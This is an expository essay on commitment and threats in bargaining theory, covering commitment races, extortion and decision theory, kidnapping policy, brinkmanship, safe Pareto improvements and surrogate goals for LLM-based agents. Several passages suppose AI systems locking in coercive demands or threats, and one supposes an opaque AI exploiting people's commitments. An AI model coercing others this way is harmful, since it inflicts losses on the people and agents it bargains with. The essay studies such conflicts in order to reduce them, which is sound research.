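An agent can bind itself to a demand as well as to a promise. Schelling's house buyer did this by betting that he wouldn't pay more than $16,000. If the seller had made a similar bet that he wouldn't accept less than $18,000, the sale could have failed even though the house was worth $20,000 to the buyer.

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, was the first to model this idea formally. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns privately how much it would lose by backing down, then either stands firm or accepts the other's terms. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports the surprising result that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium of this model carries some risk of disagreement.

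Weak commitments may be dangerous because they encourage bargainers to test them. Suppose one side expects the other to back down whenever it can do so without losing much, and thinks this will be possible nine times in ten. If the first side demands 60 out of 100 and stands firm, it averages 54, more than the 50 it would get from an even split. But one time in ten, the other side can't back down and both get nothing.

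Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, study bargainers who can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit. Suppose two sides are dividing 100, where two flexible sides split it evenly, a flexible side accepts whatever a committed side leaves, and incompatible commitments destroy the whole amount.

Committing to 50 or less is pointless, because staying flexible does at least as well and avoids the cost of committing. Each side can therefore expect the other, if it commits, to demand more than half. A commitment to 60 then brings 60 against a flexible opponent and nothing against a committed one. A side does better by committing to the full 100 with 60% probability and otherwise staying flexible. This averages 80 against a flexible opponent, does no worse against a committed one, and saves the cost of committing 40% of the time. The same reasoning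 applies to any commitment between 50 and 100, so a side should only ever commit to the full amount.

If commitments never fail, this reasoning allows three outcomes. Either side may take everything while the other stays flexible, or there may be a high probability of conflict. If commitments sometimes fail, it allows only one, a bad one in which both sides try to commit. Suppose each attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the other side is making one. Staying flexible brings an average of 5, since the other side's attempt fails one time in ten and the two then split the 100. Trying to commit brings an average of 9.5, minus the small cost of the attempt, because one's own attempt may succeed when the other's fails. Both sides therefore try, and 81% of the time both succeed and destroy the 100. In general, if attempts succeed with probability q, conflict occurs with probability q².

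This result depends on when the sides can commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that such clashes may be unavoidable if the sides can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin and can't be sure the attempts will succeed.

The number of bargainers also matters. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare the least they will accept. If everyone must agree, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only when the players are few enough and their commitments reliable enough. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, perhaps because the others can reach a deal without a player who holds out. A coercer and its target don't have this option, since neither can settle without the other.

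### Two demands for 60

Moderate demands can also clash. Suppose two sides must each commit to demanding either 60 or 40 out of 100, without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 evenly. If both demand 60, they fight and each loses c. The table shows the results when c is 50.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | Each gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
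| A demands 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | Each loses 50 |

There are two peaceful equilibria, in which one side demands 60 and the other demands 40. The side that gets 40 has no reason to demand more, because it would then lose 50. There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. If the other side demands 60 with probability p, demanding 60 brings 60(1 - p) - cp on average, while demanding 40 brings 50(1 - p) + 40p. The two are equal when

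p = 10/(50 + c).

When c is 50, each side demands 60 with a probability of 10%, so they fight in 1% of encounters. But a side that demands 60 has a 10% chance of meeting the same demand. If every demand for 60 counts as a threat, the execution rate is therefore 10%. (A larger c lowers it in this game, although Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that costlier conflict is not always less likely.)

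Rationality alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the two sides will play. Two equally able agents with the same information may have no reason to expect either one in particular to get the 60. If each thinks the other will give way, both demand 60 and they fight, even though each made the best choice given its expectations.

Powell doubts that an equilibrium can explain much about war if another equilibrium is better for both sides, unless there is a convincing theory of why they would play the worse one. This objection has less force here because neither peaceful equilibrium is better for both sides. Each side averages 49 when both choose at random, while a peaceful equilibrium gives one side 60 and the other only 40. A coin toss to decide who demands 60 would give each side an average of 50, but they would have to agree to it before committing themselves.

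### Setting a precedent

Moderate commitments can be more attractive when players expect to bargain again. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) considers two players who divide the same amount in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay to commit to a share of at least half. If their commitments are incompatible, they lose that period's amount. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they made, so a player who gives in once may get a poor share for a long time.

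Players in a one-off version of this game would never commit to less than the full amount. When they face each other repeatedly, committing to half protects a player against a damaging precedent. But if both always did this, either could save the cost of committing by staying flexible, and the other could then take everything. In Pei's equilibrium, each player therefore demands everything just often enough to give the other a reason to commit.

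Suppose 100 is at stake in each period, committing costs 1, and the players value the next period 99% as much as the current one. If they start from an even split, Pei's equations imply that each demands half about 99% of the time, stays flexible about 1% of the time, and demands everything about once in 5,000 periods. Their commitments clash about once in 2,500 periods.

Pei proves that nearly peaceful equilibria exist when players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly. But patience doesn't guarantee a nearly peaceful outcome, because there are other equilibria in which, once a player has taken everything, both players almost always demand everything in later periods.

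### Racing to commit first

If one side in the 60/40 game could commit first and prove it, the other would settle for 40. The first to commit would therefore get 20 more than the other, which gives both sides a reason to commit before thinking the matter through. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem a commitment race.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni's plan for research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

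Suppose verifying a commitment takes an hour, and each system commits to demanding 60 at a random moment unless it has already seen the other do so. If they choose their moments over a whole day, they clash about 8% of the time. If fear of coming second makes them both commit within the first two hours, they clash 75% of the time. With instant verification, the slower system would settle for 40, so there would be no conflict.

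Each system could instead demand 60 only until it discovers an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni points out that others might make high demands to exploit a system that backs down in this way, so it may prefer an unconditional commitment. The conditional commitments of Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem because they let each side respond toughly to a tough commitment, but they can't help once both sides are locked into simpler commitments. DiGiovanni plans to promote safe Pareto improvements, which can make such clashes less harmful without changing what each side demands.

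### Disagreement over what is fair

Agents might avoid incompatible demands by asking only for what is fair, but they may disagree about what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues give an example in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), in which two people want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, one gets a payoff of 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing.

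Bach gives the larger total, and Stravinsky gives the more equal result. Tossing a coin gives the two people averages of 3 and 1.5, which has the largest product, another common standard of fairness. All three standards are impartial, but each leads to a different choice. Impartiality can still rule out some demands. If one option gave the two people 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial standard would favour the second.

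Stastny and colleagues trained artificial agents separately and then had them play together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically cooperated. They did slightly worse in games like the concert example when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed.

In another game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Their total payoff was highest when they collected certain coins together, but this favoured one of them. An agent concerned with equality would sometimes let the less favoured agent take a coin alone. Some agents mistook behaviour based on a different standard of fairness for cheating, so they carried out threatened punishments against partners that were trying to cooperate.

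Agents that could accept several standards did much better. In the simplest game, coordination failed only when the two agents shared no acceptable standard. But an agent that would accept either the largest total or a more equal division got the more equal division whenever its partner would accept nothing else. Each agent therefore has a reason to insist on the standard that favours it, which recreates the problem of two demands for 60.

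These agents were simple and knew each other's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues suggest that more capable agents might be able to discuss their standards and agree on one. But the temptation to hold out comes from the payoffs, so greater ability alone wouldn't remove it.

### When more commitment power helps

In the two-period game, A always attacks because B can't bind itself to pay A later. If it could, both sides would prefer any settlement that gave A between 150 and 170 of the 200. But agents that can bind themselves to payments can probably bind themselves to demands too.

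Suppose A commits to demanding either 165 or 155, while B commits to keeping either 45 or 35. If both choose the smaller demand, they settle on 160 for A and 40 for B. If both choose the larger demand, they fight. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each makes the larger demand half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time. Both still do much better than they would in a certain war, by 7.5 each on average.

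The same power to commit does harm when the sides would have settled without it. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, two bargainers who couldn't commit would split a prize of 100 peacefully. If they can make cheap commitments that succeed half the time, they fight 25% of the time, and if the success rate rises to 90%, they fight 81% of the time. Once they have this power, they can avoid fighting entirely only if commitments never fail, and then one side takes everything.

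## Whether refusing to give in prevents threats or gets them carried out

In most models of threats, the target gives in if it would lose less by meeting the demand than by suffering the harm. If the target in the running example never gives in, and the coercer knows this from the start, a threat would gain the coercer nothing, and it would lose 20 by carrying the threat out. It therefore makes no threat, and the target loses nothing. Some theorists conclude that ideally rational agents would all refuse in this way, so nobody would threaten them. Others think that a coercer may commit itself to the threat anyway, and that a target that never gives in will then suffer the harm.

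### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Causal decision theory tells agents to choose the act with the best effects. Once the coercer has bound itself to carrying out its threat, a target that follows this theory and hasn't bound itself beforehand will give up 50 to avoid losing 60, so the coercer has a reason to threaten it.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend a different rule, which is that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, including the output's effects through anyone else who runs or predicts that procedure. Suppose an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If the agent treats her twin's choice as fixed, she defects, and so does her twin. If she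 follows the new rule, she recognises that both will reach the same conclusion, so she cooperates.

A good predictor resembles a twin because its forecast depends on the same reasoning as the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare predictor and agent to calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to a sum although neither affects the other. When a coercer predicts well, its target is therefore choosing between a policy of giving in, which attracts threats, and a policy of refusing, which mostly doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that agents who reason this way resist extortion without binding themselves in advance.

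A policy of refusing works better the more accurately the coercer predicts who will refuse. Suppose the coercer predicts correctly 95% of the time, threatens only targets it expects to pay, and has bound itself to punish refusals. Giving in to a threat loses the target 50, and being punished for refusing loses it 60. In 100 encounters, a target that always pays receives 95 threats and loses 4,750, while a target that always refuses receives five threats and loses 300. With these losses, refusing is the better policy as long as the predictions are right more than about 55% of the time.

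Refusal makes threats rare, but the coercer carries out all five threats it still makes against the target that refuses, and none of its threats against the target that pays. The harm would fall to zero only if the coercer predicted refusals perfectly.

### Refusing a blackmailer who has already threatened

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz objects that a policy can be useful even if some of the acts it requires are irrational. In his example, a target can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. The blackmailer predicts responses extremely well, but not infallibly. Schwarz thinks the target would be insane not to pay, because it is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid that.

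If ruin is as bad as losing $10,000, refusing is the better policy in this case only if the blackmailer's predictions are right more than 99.99% of the time. So a small demand backed by the threat of a large harm is hard to resist, even for an agent that chooses policies.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about such cases from neutral premises. Agents that pay do better once they face a threat, while agents that refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats. An engineer might therefore prefer to build an agent that refuses, but the better choice depends on the environment, since someone could punish agents for following functional decision theory.

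He also points out that an agent who values revenge can deter blackmail while following causal decision theory. In the running example, a target that values revenge at more than 10 would rather refuse than pay 50. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), adds that agents can make their behaviour depend on one another's source code without adopting an unusual decision theory. The argument for refusal therefore depends on whether the coercer will learn of the refusal and adapt to it, not on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about rational choice.

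### When the coercer refuses to adapt

A footnote in *Research priorities for preventing threats*, a list of open questions, gives the argument for the case where the coercer is a perfect predictor. If the coercer predicts that the target will give in, it won't need to carry out the threat. If it predicts a refusal, it won't make the threat.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it just as plausible that the coercer verifiably commits to carrying out the threat, and the target foresees this and gives in. There is no obvious solution even when both agents can simulate each other perfectly. The table applies this to the running example, with a demand of 50.

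| | Target always refuses | Target pays if the coercer is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer threatens only targets that will pay | No threat, and neither loses anything | Coercer gains 50, target loses 50 |
| Coercer threatens everyone and punishes every refusal | Coercer loses 20, target loses 60 | Coercer gains 50, target loses 50 |

The top left and bottom right cells are both equilibria. In one the coercer adapts to the target, and in the other the target adapts to the coercer. If each side expects the other to adapt, they end up in the bottom left cell and the coercer carries out its threat.

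A comment below *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that a coercer able to read its target's code could commit itself to threatening without reading it, and so might not notice a refusal. A target could likewise ignore any evidence that the coercer has committed itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent, which follows the plan that looked best before it learned the facts of its situation, might do this.

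DiGiovanni argues that updatelessness doesn't determine which side gives way. If two updateless agents both avoid reacting to each other's demands, they can clash just as two sides can when each commits to a demand without seeing the other's.

Being better at predicting the other side may even be a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that an agent can gain by making commitments the other side can see, because the other side then has to respond to them. An advanced AI system that could predict people perfectly but was opaque to them would see their commitments, but they couldn't verify the commitments it made.

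The same essay also gives a reason why updateless agents might not make threats. Before an agent learns its position, it might think it is equally likely to be the coercer or the target. In the running example, a successful threat moves 50 from one side to the other, so the agent gains nothing on average. When a threat fails, the two sides lose a total of 80, so the agent loses 40 on average. If its decision is closely correlated with other agents' decisions, it does better with a policy of never threatening anyone. This reason is much weaker for an agent that always expected to be the stronger side.

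### Twenty targets and one who resists

A coercer with only one target has nothing to gain by punishing someone who will never pay. Stuart Armstrong, in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, argues that having other targets gives the coercer a reason to punish. Suppose a gang has twenty targets and one resists. The gang can burn down that target's shop to show the other nineteen that it is serious. It might even want one target to resist, because burning one shop could make all the others comply.

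The reputation models follow the same logic. Armstrong adds that having a well-known principle of never giving in doesn't protect the target, because the harm is meant to influence somebody else.

Refusing protects the targets if enough of them refuse. Suppose the coercer in the running example demands 50 from each of the twenty targets and has to punish every refusal, at a cost of 20, to keep the others paying. If 14 refuse, it collects 300 from the other six and spends 280 on punishment, so it still makes a profit of 20 while carrying out 70% of its threats. If 15 refuse, it collects 250 and spends 300, so it would do better to stop. Each additional refusal therefore causes more harm until three-quarters of the targets refuse.

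Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, in which someone threatens to wreck a mutually beneficial deal unless they get better terms. A reputation for carrying out such threats doesn't help the threatener, because other partners will offer them fewer and worse deals, or none. Victims of extortion can't stay away, so brinkmanship is easier to resist. Armstrong thinks the number of agents on each side also matters.

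| Coercers | Targets | What Armstrong expects |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No best behaviour, and extortion and brinkmanship are much the same, as between the Cold War superpowers |
| One | Many | Extortion works because the coercer can make an example of someone |
| Many | One | The target resists so as not to encourage others, and the coercers have no other targets to impress |
| Many | Many | Hard to predict, with several fairly stable equilibria |

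A target can also try to deter a threat by threatening to retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* returns to the woman who can destroy $10,000 of a man's money at a cost of $500 to herself. Suppose he can destroy $2,000 of hers at a cost of $1,000 to himself, and is certain to do so if she carries out her threat. Carrying it out would then cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. She has much less reason to threaten him, but the harm is greater if she carries out the threat.

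The essay also considers dividing his $10,000 among ten people. If they don't help one another, she can threaten each of them separately. If they all retaliate together, she has less to gain from threatening any one of them and just as much to lose.

### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An agent has to recognise threats before it can refuse them. Armstrong has argued that extortion differs from an offer to trade mainly in the default, which is what would happen if nobody made a demand. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while a threat would leave the target worse off. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default might be what an agent would do if it were just pursuing its own interests, but says the notion is vague.

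Suppose an upstream country asks its downstream neighbour for 30 in return for not building a dam that would cost the neighbour 60. If the upstream country would gain 10 from the dam, it is offering a trade, and both sides benefit from the payment. If the upstream country would lose 20 from the dam, it is making a threat. The neighbour may not know which is true, and the upstream country has a reason to claim that it wants the dam. A neighbour that refuses every such request avoids encouraging threats, but it also loses 60 whenever the upstream country really wants to build.

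The two countries may also disagree about their rights. The upstream country may think building on its own land is the default, while its neighbour thinks the default is an undisturbed river. If the neighbour threatens sanctions, each country can see itself as the victim of extortion. When both refuse on principle to give in, the upstream country builds the dam and its neighbour imposes the sanctions.

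Even a clear default can lead to odd results. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency. A pure egoist wouldn't help by default, so the law is technically extortion, although the average person has reason to support it and could regard it as a trade.

Market power can also blur Armstrong's distinction between extortion and brinkmanship. A commenter on his essay asked about a dominant buyer such as Walmart, which might accept only suppliers with very low prices. One reply was that this is closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible customer can't walk away.

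### Accepting five unfair demands in six

An agent that rejects every unfair demand will often clash with others whose idea of fairness differs slightly. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a softer policy. In the game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other, the responder, either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder that considers only the effects of accepting will take $1. A responder known to reject anything below $9 can get $9 from a proposer that predicts this and adapts. If each player wants the other to adapt, the result is what Yudkowsky calls "precommitment warfare".

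In his proposal, the responder accepts any offer it considers fair and accepts worse offers only some of the time. Suppose 100 is at stake and a fair split is 50 each. If the other side demands 60 and the responder accepts with probability p, the other side gets 60p on average. This is less than the 50 it would get from a fair demand only if p is below 5/6. The table shows this limit for several demands. At the limit, the other side gets the same on average as it would from a fair demand.

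| Demand | Highest acceptance rate | Rate of breakdown | Responder's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 98% | 2% | 48 |
| 60 | 83% | 17% | 33 |
| 75 | 67% | 33% | 17 |
| 90 | 56% | 44% | 6 |

The responder has to accept slightly less often than these rates, so when the other side demands 60, more than one encounter in six ends without a deal. The responder still averages about 33, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing. If it always accepted, it would get 40, but others would have no reason to demand less than 60.

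The same reasoning applies to a proposer facing a responder that insists on 90. Yudkowsky suggests offering 90 no more than about 55% of the time, at least if someone designed the responder to be stubborn. A farmer has no reason to apply this policy to a field that yields little grain, because its low yield isn't meant to influence him.

Bargaining doesn't break down if both sides agree about what is fair. If they honestly disagree, some waste is needed to give neither side a reason to exaggerate. Yudkowsky made his proposal in response to Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no incentive to lie about their preferences. He acknowledges that nobody has formally derived a solution for two agents that both reason this way.

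The figure of 5/6 also assumes that a breakdown costs nothing beyond the lost deal. If the other side demands D, would get F from a fair outcome and loses c in a breakdown, the responder's acceptance rate must be below

(F + c)/(D + c).

In the running example, the fair outcome is presumably no threat at all, so F is 0. If the coercer demands 50 and carrying out the threat would cost it 20, the target must pay less than two times in seven to keep the threat unprofitable. If the coercer threatens it anyway, more than five threats in seven end in harm, and the target loses about 57 on average, only slightly less than if it always refused. If carrying out the threat cost the coercer 950 instead, the target could pay almost 95% of the time without making the threat profitable. Probabilistic refusal therefore saves a target the most when carrying out the threat would also be very costly to the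 coercer.

DiGiovanni argues that refusing to give in prevents conflict only if nearly all agents adopt this policy or the other side chooses its demand in response to the target's policy. He doubts the first condition because agents may have to commit before they are very capable, and because agents with the same decision theory may still have different evidence and approximate the theory in different ways. He doubts the second because the target refuses to respond to the other side, and the other side may, by the same logic, refuse to respond to the target.

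He has a similar objection to another of Yudkowsky's ideas, in which the two sides make concessions that waste part of the stake. Suppose A thinks 50–50 is fair, while B wants 60 and would leave A with 40. They might settle on 38 for A and 48 for B, wasting the other 14. Neither gains by insisting on its own standard, because each gets 2 less than it would have by accepting the other's. But if B expects A to back down without this procedure, B may refuse to take part, since a safer form of disagreement could encourage A to demand more. A could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if B had refused.

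DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, because aggressive demands are usually riskier than fair ones, which a wider range of agents will accept. He disputes the claim that a policy of refusal would make conflict among such agents almost impossible.

### Governments that don't pay kidnappers

The predictions that refusal prevents threats and that it gets them carried out rest on different assumptions.

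| | Refusal prevents threats if | Refusal gets threats carried out if |
|---|---|---|
| Who commits first | The target settles its policy first and the coercer adapts | The coercer commits first, or commits without checking the target's policy |
| Who is watching | Other coercers see that threats don't pay | Other targets see what happens to those who refuse |
| What is known | The coercer knows the target will refuse, and they agree on what counts as a threat | The coercer expects payment, or they disagree about the default |

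A government that announces it will never pay kidnappers tries to meet the conditions in the middle column. It commits itself in advance, and many potential hostage-takers can see how it responds.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions, using a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnappings to shift over time. From 2001 to 2013, successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

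If refusal removed the whole increase found for 2001–2013, it would prevent 39% to 47% of kidnappings. This supports the claim that refusal discourages some threats, but many kidnappings would still take place. The effect of concessions is also hard to separate from other differences between countries, such as where their citizens travel.

Two years earlier, Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, had called the evidence that a no-concessions policy deters kidnappers "meager and unconvincing", The Times of Israel reported. He thought destroying the groups responsible was the most effective way to reduce kidnapping, although he still saw "very sound reasons" for refusing their demands. HSToday, a homeland security publication, notes that kidnappings in Latin America declined when governments destroyed the groups involved, often through brutal repression. Embassy takeovers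 also declined as governments became less willing to make concessions, but embassies were also becoming heavily fortified. These declines strengthened the belief that refusal works, even though there were other explanations.

Refusing to give in can get current hostages killed. The United States adopted its policy of refusing to give in after the Palestinian group Black September seized and killed its ambassador to Sudan, Cleo Noel, and his deputy, George Curtis Moore. HSToday reports that the captors killed the two Americans and a Belgian hostage shortly after the broadcast of remarks by the American president.

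In 2014, the Islamic State murdered two American journalists and a British aid worker. Boston University's *POV*, an opinion column, contrasts the American and British refusal to negotiate with the approach of France and Spain, which had implicitly acknowledged facilitating payments. Turkey had secured the release of 49 diplomats and family members on undisclosed terms. These cases are too few to show how much refusal raises a hostage's risk of death, but they fit Armstrong's argument in one respect. Kidnappers deal with many governments, just as a government may deal with many kidnappers, and killing one country's hostages may frighten another into paying.

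Hostage takers also differ in how much they risk by carrying out a threat. HSToday points out that kidnappers in hiding can kill their hostages and disappear, whereas hostage takers surrounded by police can't. Refusing to give in is therefore more dangerous when the authorities don't know where the hostages are.

The American policy is also less absolute than it sounds. In an interview with PopMatters, Joel Simon called it "something of a political slogan". He said the United States negotiates over Americans unjustly imprisoned by governments such as Iran's. He said it also negotiated with the Taliban over a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, but would refuse to negotiate if the same group took a journalist. A kidnapper who knows of these exceptions may reasonably hope for another.

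In the theoretical argument, the agent that refuses also suffers the harm if the threat is carried out. When a government refuses a hostage-taker's demands, the harm falls on the hostage instead. This may make it easier for a government to keep its policy than for a target that would suffer the harm itself, but it also makes the government's refusals weaker evidence of how such a target would behave.

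## How much suffering carried-out threats would cause

Even if refusing to give in made threats rare, the few that coercers carried out could cause great suffering. The relevant measure is expected harm, which depends on both how severe the harm is and how often coercers inflict it. A worse threat frightens targets more, so coercers may have to carry it out less often. Whether the lower frequency outweighs the greater harm depends on how coercers use their extra power to frighten.

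### Making the harm worse

The table shows what happens when the harm gets worse in three earlier examples: the prohibition on an act worth from 0 to 100 to the targets, the demand for money from targets whose losses the coercer doesn't know, and the clash between two sides that each commit to demanding 60 or 40 out of 100.

| Example | What gets worse | How often the harm occurs | Expected harm |
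|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The punishment rises from 80 to 100 | Falls from 20% to zero | Falls from 16 to zero |
| Demand for money | The target's largest possible loss rises from 100 to 1,000 | Rises from 40% to 49% | Rises from 8 to about 120 |
| Clash | Each side's loss from fighting rises from 50 to 450 | Falls from 1% to 0.04% | Falls from 1 to 0.36 for both sides together |

As its threat grows, the coercer that wants money does best by raising its demand from 40 to 490. A slightly larger share of targets then refuse, and each of them loses far more. If it had kept demanding 40, only 4% would have refused, and expected harm would have fallen to 0.8. In the other two examples, the demand can't rise. The deterrer still wants targets to refrain from the same act, and each side in the clash still has to choose between 60 and 40, so a greater harm only makes defiance less attractive.

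Even with a fixed demand, a moderate increase in severity can increase expected harm. If the deterrer raises its punishment from 20 to 50, expected harm rises from 16 to 25, because half the targets still commit the act and each suffers more for it. Expected harm falls only as the punishment rises above 50.

The frequency of some conflicts also depends little on how severe the threatened harm is. If one target in 100 commits the forbidden act because it never heard of the prohibition, a punishment of 100 causes an expected harm of 1 per target, and a punishment of 10,000 causes 100. The two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 at a random moment of the day clash about 8% of the time. If a larger loss doesn't make them more cautious, raising each side's loss from 50 to 450 raises their combined expected loss from about 8 to more than 70.

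### How large a harm a coercer would choose

According to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on extortion, a threat works well only under three conditions. The coercer must stand to gain more from success than it would lose by carrying out the threat. Giving in must be less bad for the target than the further loss it would suffer by refusing. And the threatened harm must hurt the target more than it hurts the coercer.

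In the running example, the target loses 60 and the coercer loses 20 if the threat is carried out, and all three conditions hold for demands between 20 and 30. A coercer fully bound to carry out its threat could get almost 60 from a target that knew it was bound, so the conditions are rules of thumb for cases where the target might resist.

If the harm and the coercer's loss from carrying it out were both ten times as large, the conditions would hold for demands between 200 and 300. A coercer facing a target with only 25 to give would do better with the smaller threat, because the larger one would risk 200 to gain 25. The essay concludes that coercers wouldn't necessarily choose the largest threat available, but leaves open how they would choose.

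The amount of suffering depends heavily on what carrying out the harm costs the coercer. Suppose each target owns 100, and five targets in 100 refuse to pay no matter what the coercer threatens. Threatening a harm slightly above 100 is enough to take everything from the other 95. If the harm costs the coercer a third of what it costs the target, the coercer would lose by threatening a harm of 6,000, because it would spend 2,000 on each refusal. That averages 100 per target, more than the average of 95 it collects.

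If inflicting the harm costs 20 regardless of its size, the coercer spends an average of 1 per target, so it has no financial reason to avoid the larger threat, which would cause an expected harm of 300 per target. It may have a reason to prefer the larger threat if targets doubt that it will follow through. By Ellsberg's rule, a target that sees a 5% chance of punishment will pay 50 only if the harm exceeds 1,000.

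The defences the essay suggests change these conditions. Making extortion a crime gives the coercer more to lose. If a target hides what it values, the coercer will find it harder to identify the most effective threat. And if agents shared more of their values, harming one of them would be more likely to hurt the coercer too.

### Threatening a risk of disaster

A coercer may have only one harm to threaten, and inflicting it may leave the coercer worse off. Shavell and Spier found that such a threat extracts no money if the coercer can't commit in advance to carrying it out. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, show that this can change if the coercer can threaten a risk of the harm instead. They define brinkmanship as the ability to take a visible action that might lead to war or another outcome that is bad for both sides.

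The unbound coercer in the running example would lose 20 by punishing a refusal. Suppose it demands 1 every month, starting now, and both sides value next month's money at 98% of this month's. The payments are then worth 50 in total. If the target misses a payment, the coercer takes an action with a 10% chance of causing the harm.

The coercer has a reason to take this risk. One time in ten it loses 20, but otherwise it resumes collecting payments worth 49, so it gains about 42 on average. If it did nothing, the target would conclude that it could safely stop paying, and the coercer would get nothing more. The target also has a reason to pay. Skipping a payment saves it 1 but brings a 10% risk of losing 60 instead of the 49 it would otherwise have paid, an average added loss of 1.1.

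A punishment that was certain to happen wouldn't work the same way, because it would leave the coercer with no future payments to protect. Schwarz and Sonin prove that a coercer able to threaten a risk can extract almost everything the target would lose in a war, provided the coercer would rather take the risk than give up the payments. In equilibrium, the target always pays and the coercer never has to take the risk.

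The same logic applies to harms that a coercer can inflict a little at a time. Schwarz and Sonin cite the chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who refused an order to return home. He had secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain, and he demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything could have made him a despised traitor in both countries, so the French government did not take him seriously. He then published a pamphlet with short extracts and hints of more. France let him stay and paid him an allowance.

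Brinkmanship can also be part of an equilibrium in which disasters happen. In one case Schwarz and Sonin describe, the coercer has to risk disaster every five years, because the target would stop paying if it didn't. With a 10% risk each time, the chance of a disaster within ten episodes is 65%. The model allows both this equilibrium and the peaceful one, so it doesn't predict how often disasters would happen.

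In the 1980s, the economist Barry Nalebuff and Powell modelled nuclear crises in which each side can raise the risk of disaster or back down, without being sure how much risk the other will accept. If every round carries a 2% risk, a ten-round crisis has an 18% chance of ending in disaster. This can happen even if neither side wants it, because each may expect the other to back down soon.

Brinkmanship makes severe threats easier to use. A coercer that wouldn't dare to inflict a harm of 6,000 might accept a 1% chance of causing it, which has the same expected harm as inflicting a harm of 60 for certain. But if the coercer can't keep the risk that low, the more severe threat increases the expected harm.

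### Changing what happens when bargaining fails

Agents that can't rule out conflict might still be able to replace the harm with something less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that makes none of them worse off, and at least one of them better off in some cases, whatever their original strategies. It is "safe" because it doesn't depend on predicting how the bargaining would have gone.

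*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each country's representative decides whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If only one country sends an army, it can invade, so both send armies.

| | B demands the desert | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
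| A demands the desert | War, and each loses 3 | A gets 2, B gets 0 |
| A holds back | A gets 0, B gets 2 | Each gets 1 |

The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and send only a political leader to claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, there is no war and each country gets 1. But each representative must treat this outcome as if it were a loss of 3, perhaps because its pay depends on it. The representatives then face the same choices as in the table, so they should make the same decisions, but two leaders now meet in the desert whenever there would have been a war.

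In the equilibrium where both representatives choose at random, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they would go to war one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But both countries can agree to the change without knowing these odds, because it replaces the worst outcome and leaves the others unchanged.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. They also assume that the representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion.

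### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what really matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. Bob could have made his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, she would lose $100 and Bob's business would be unharmed.

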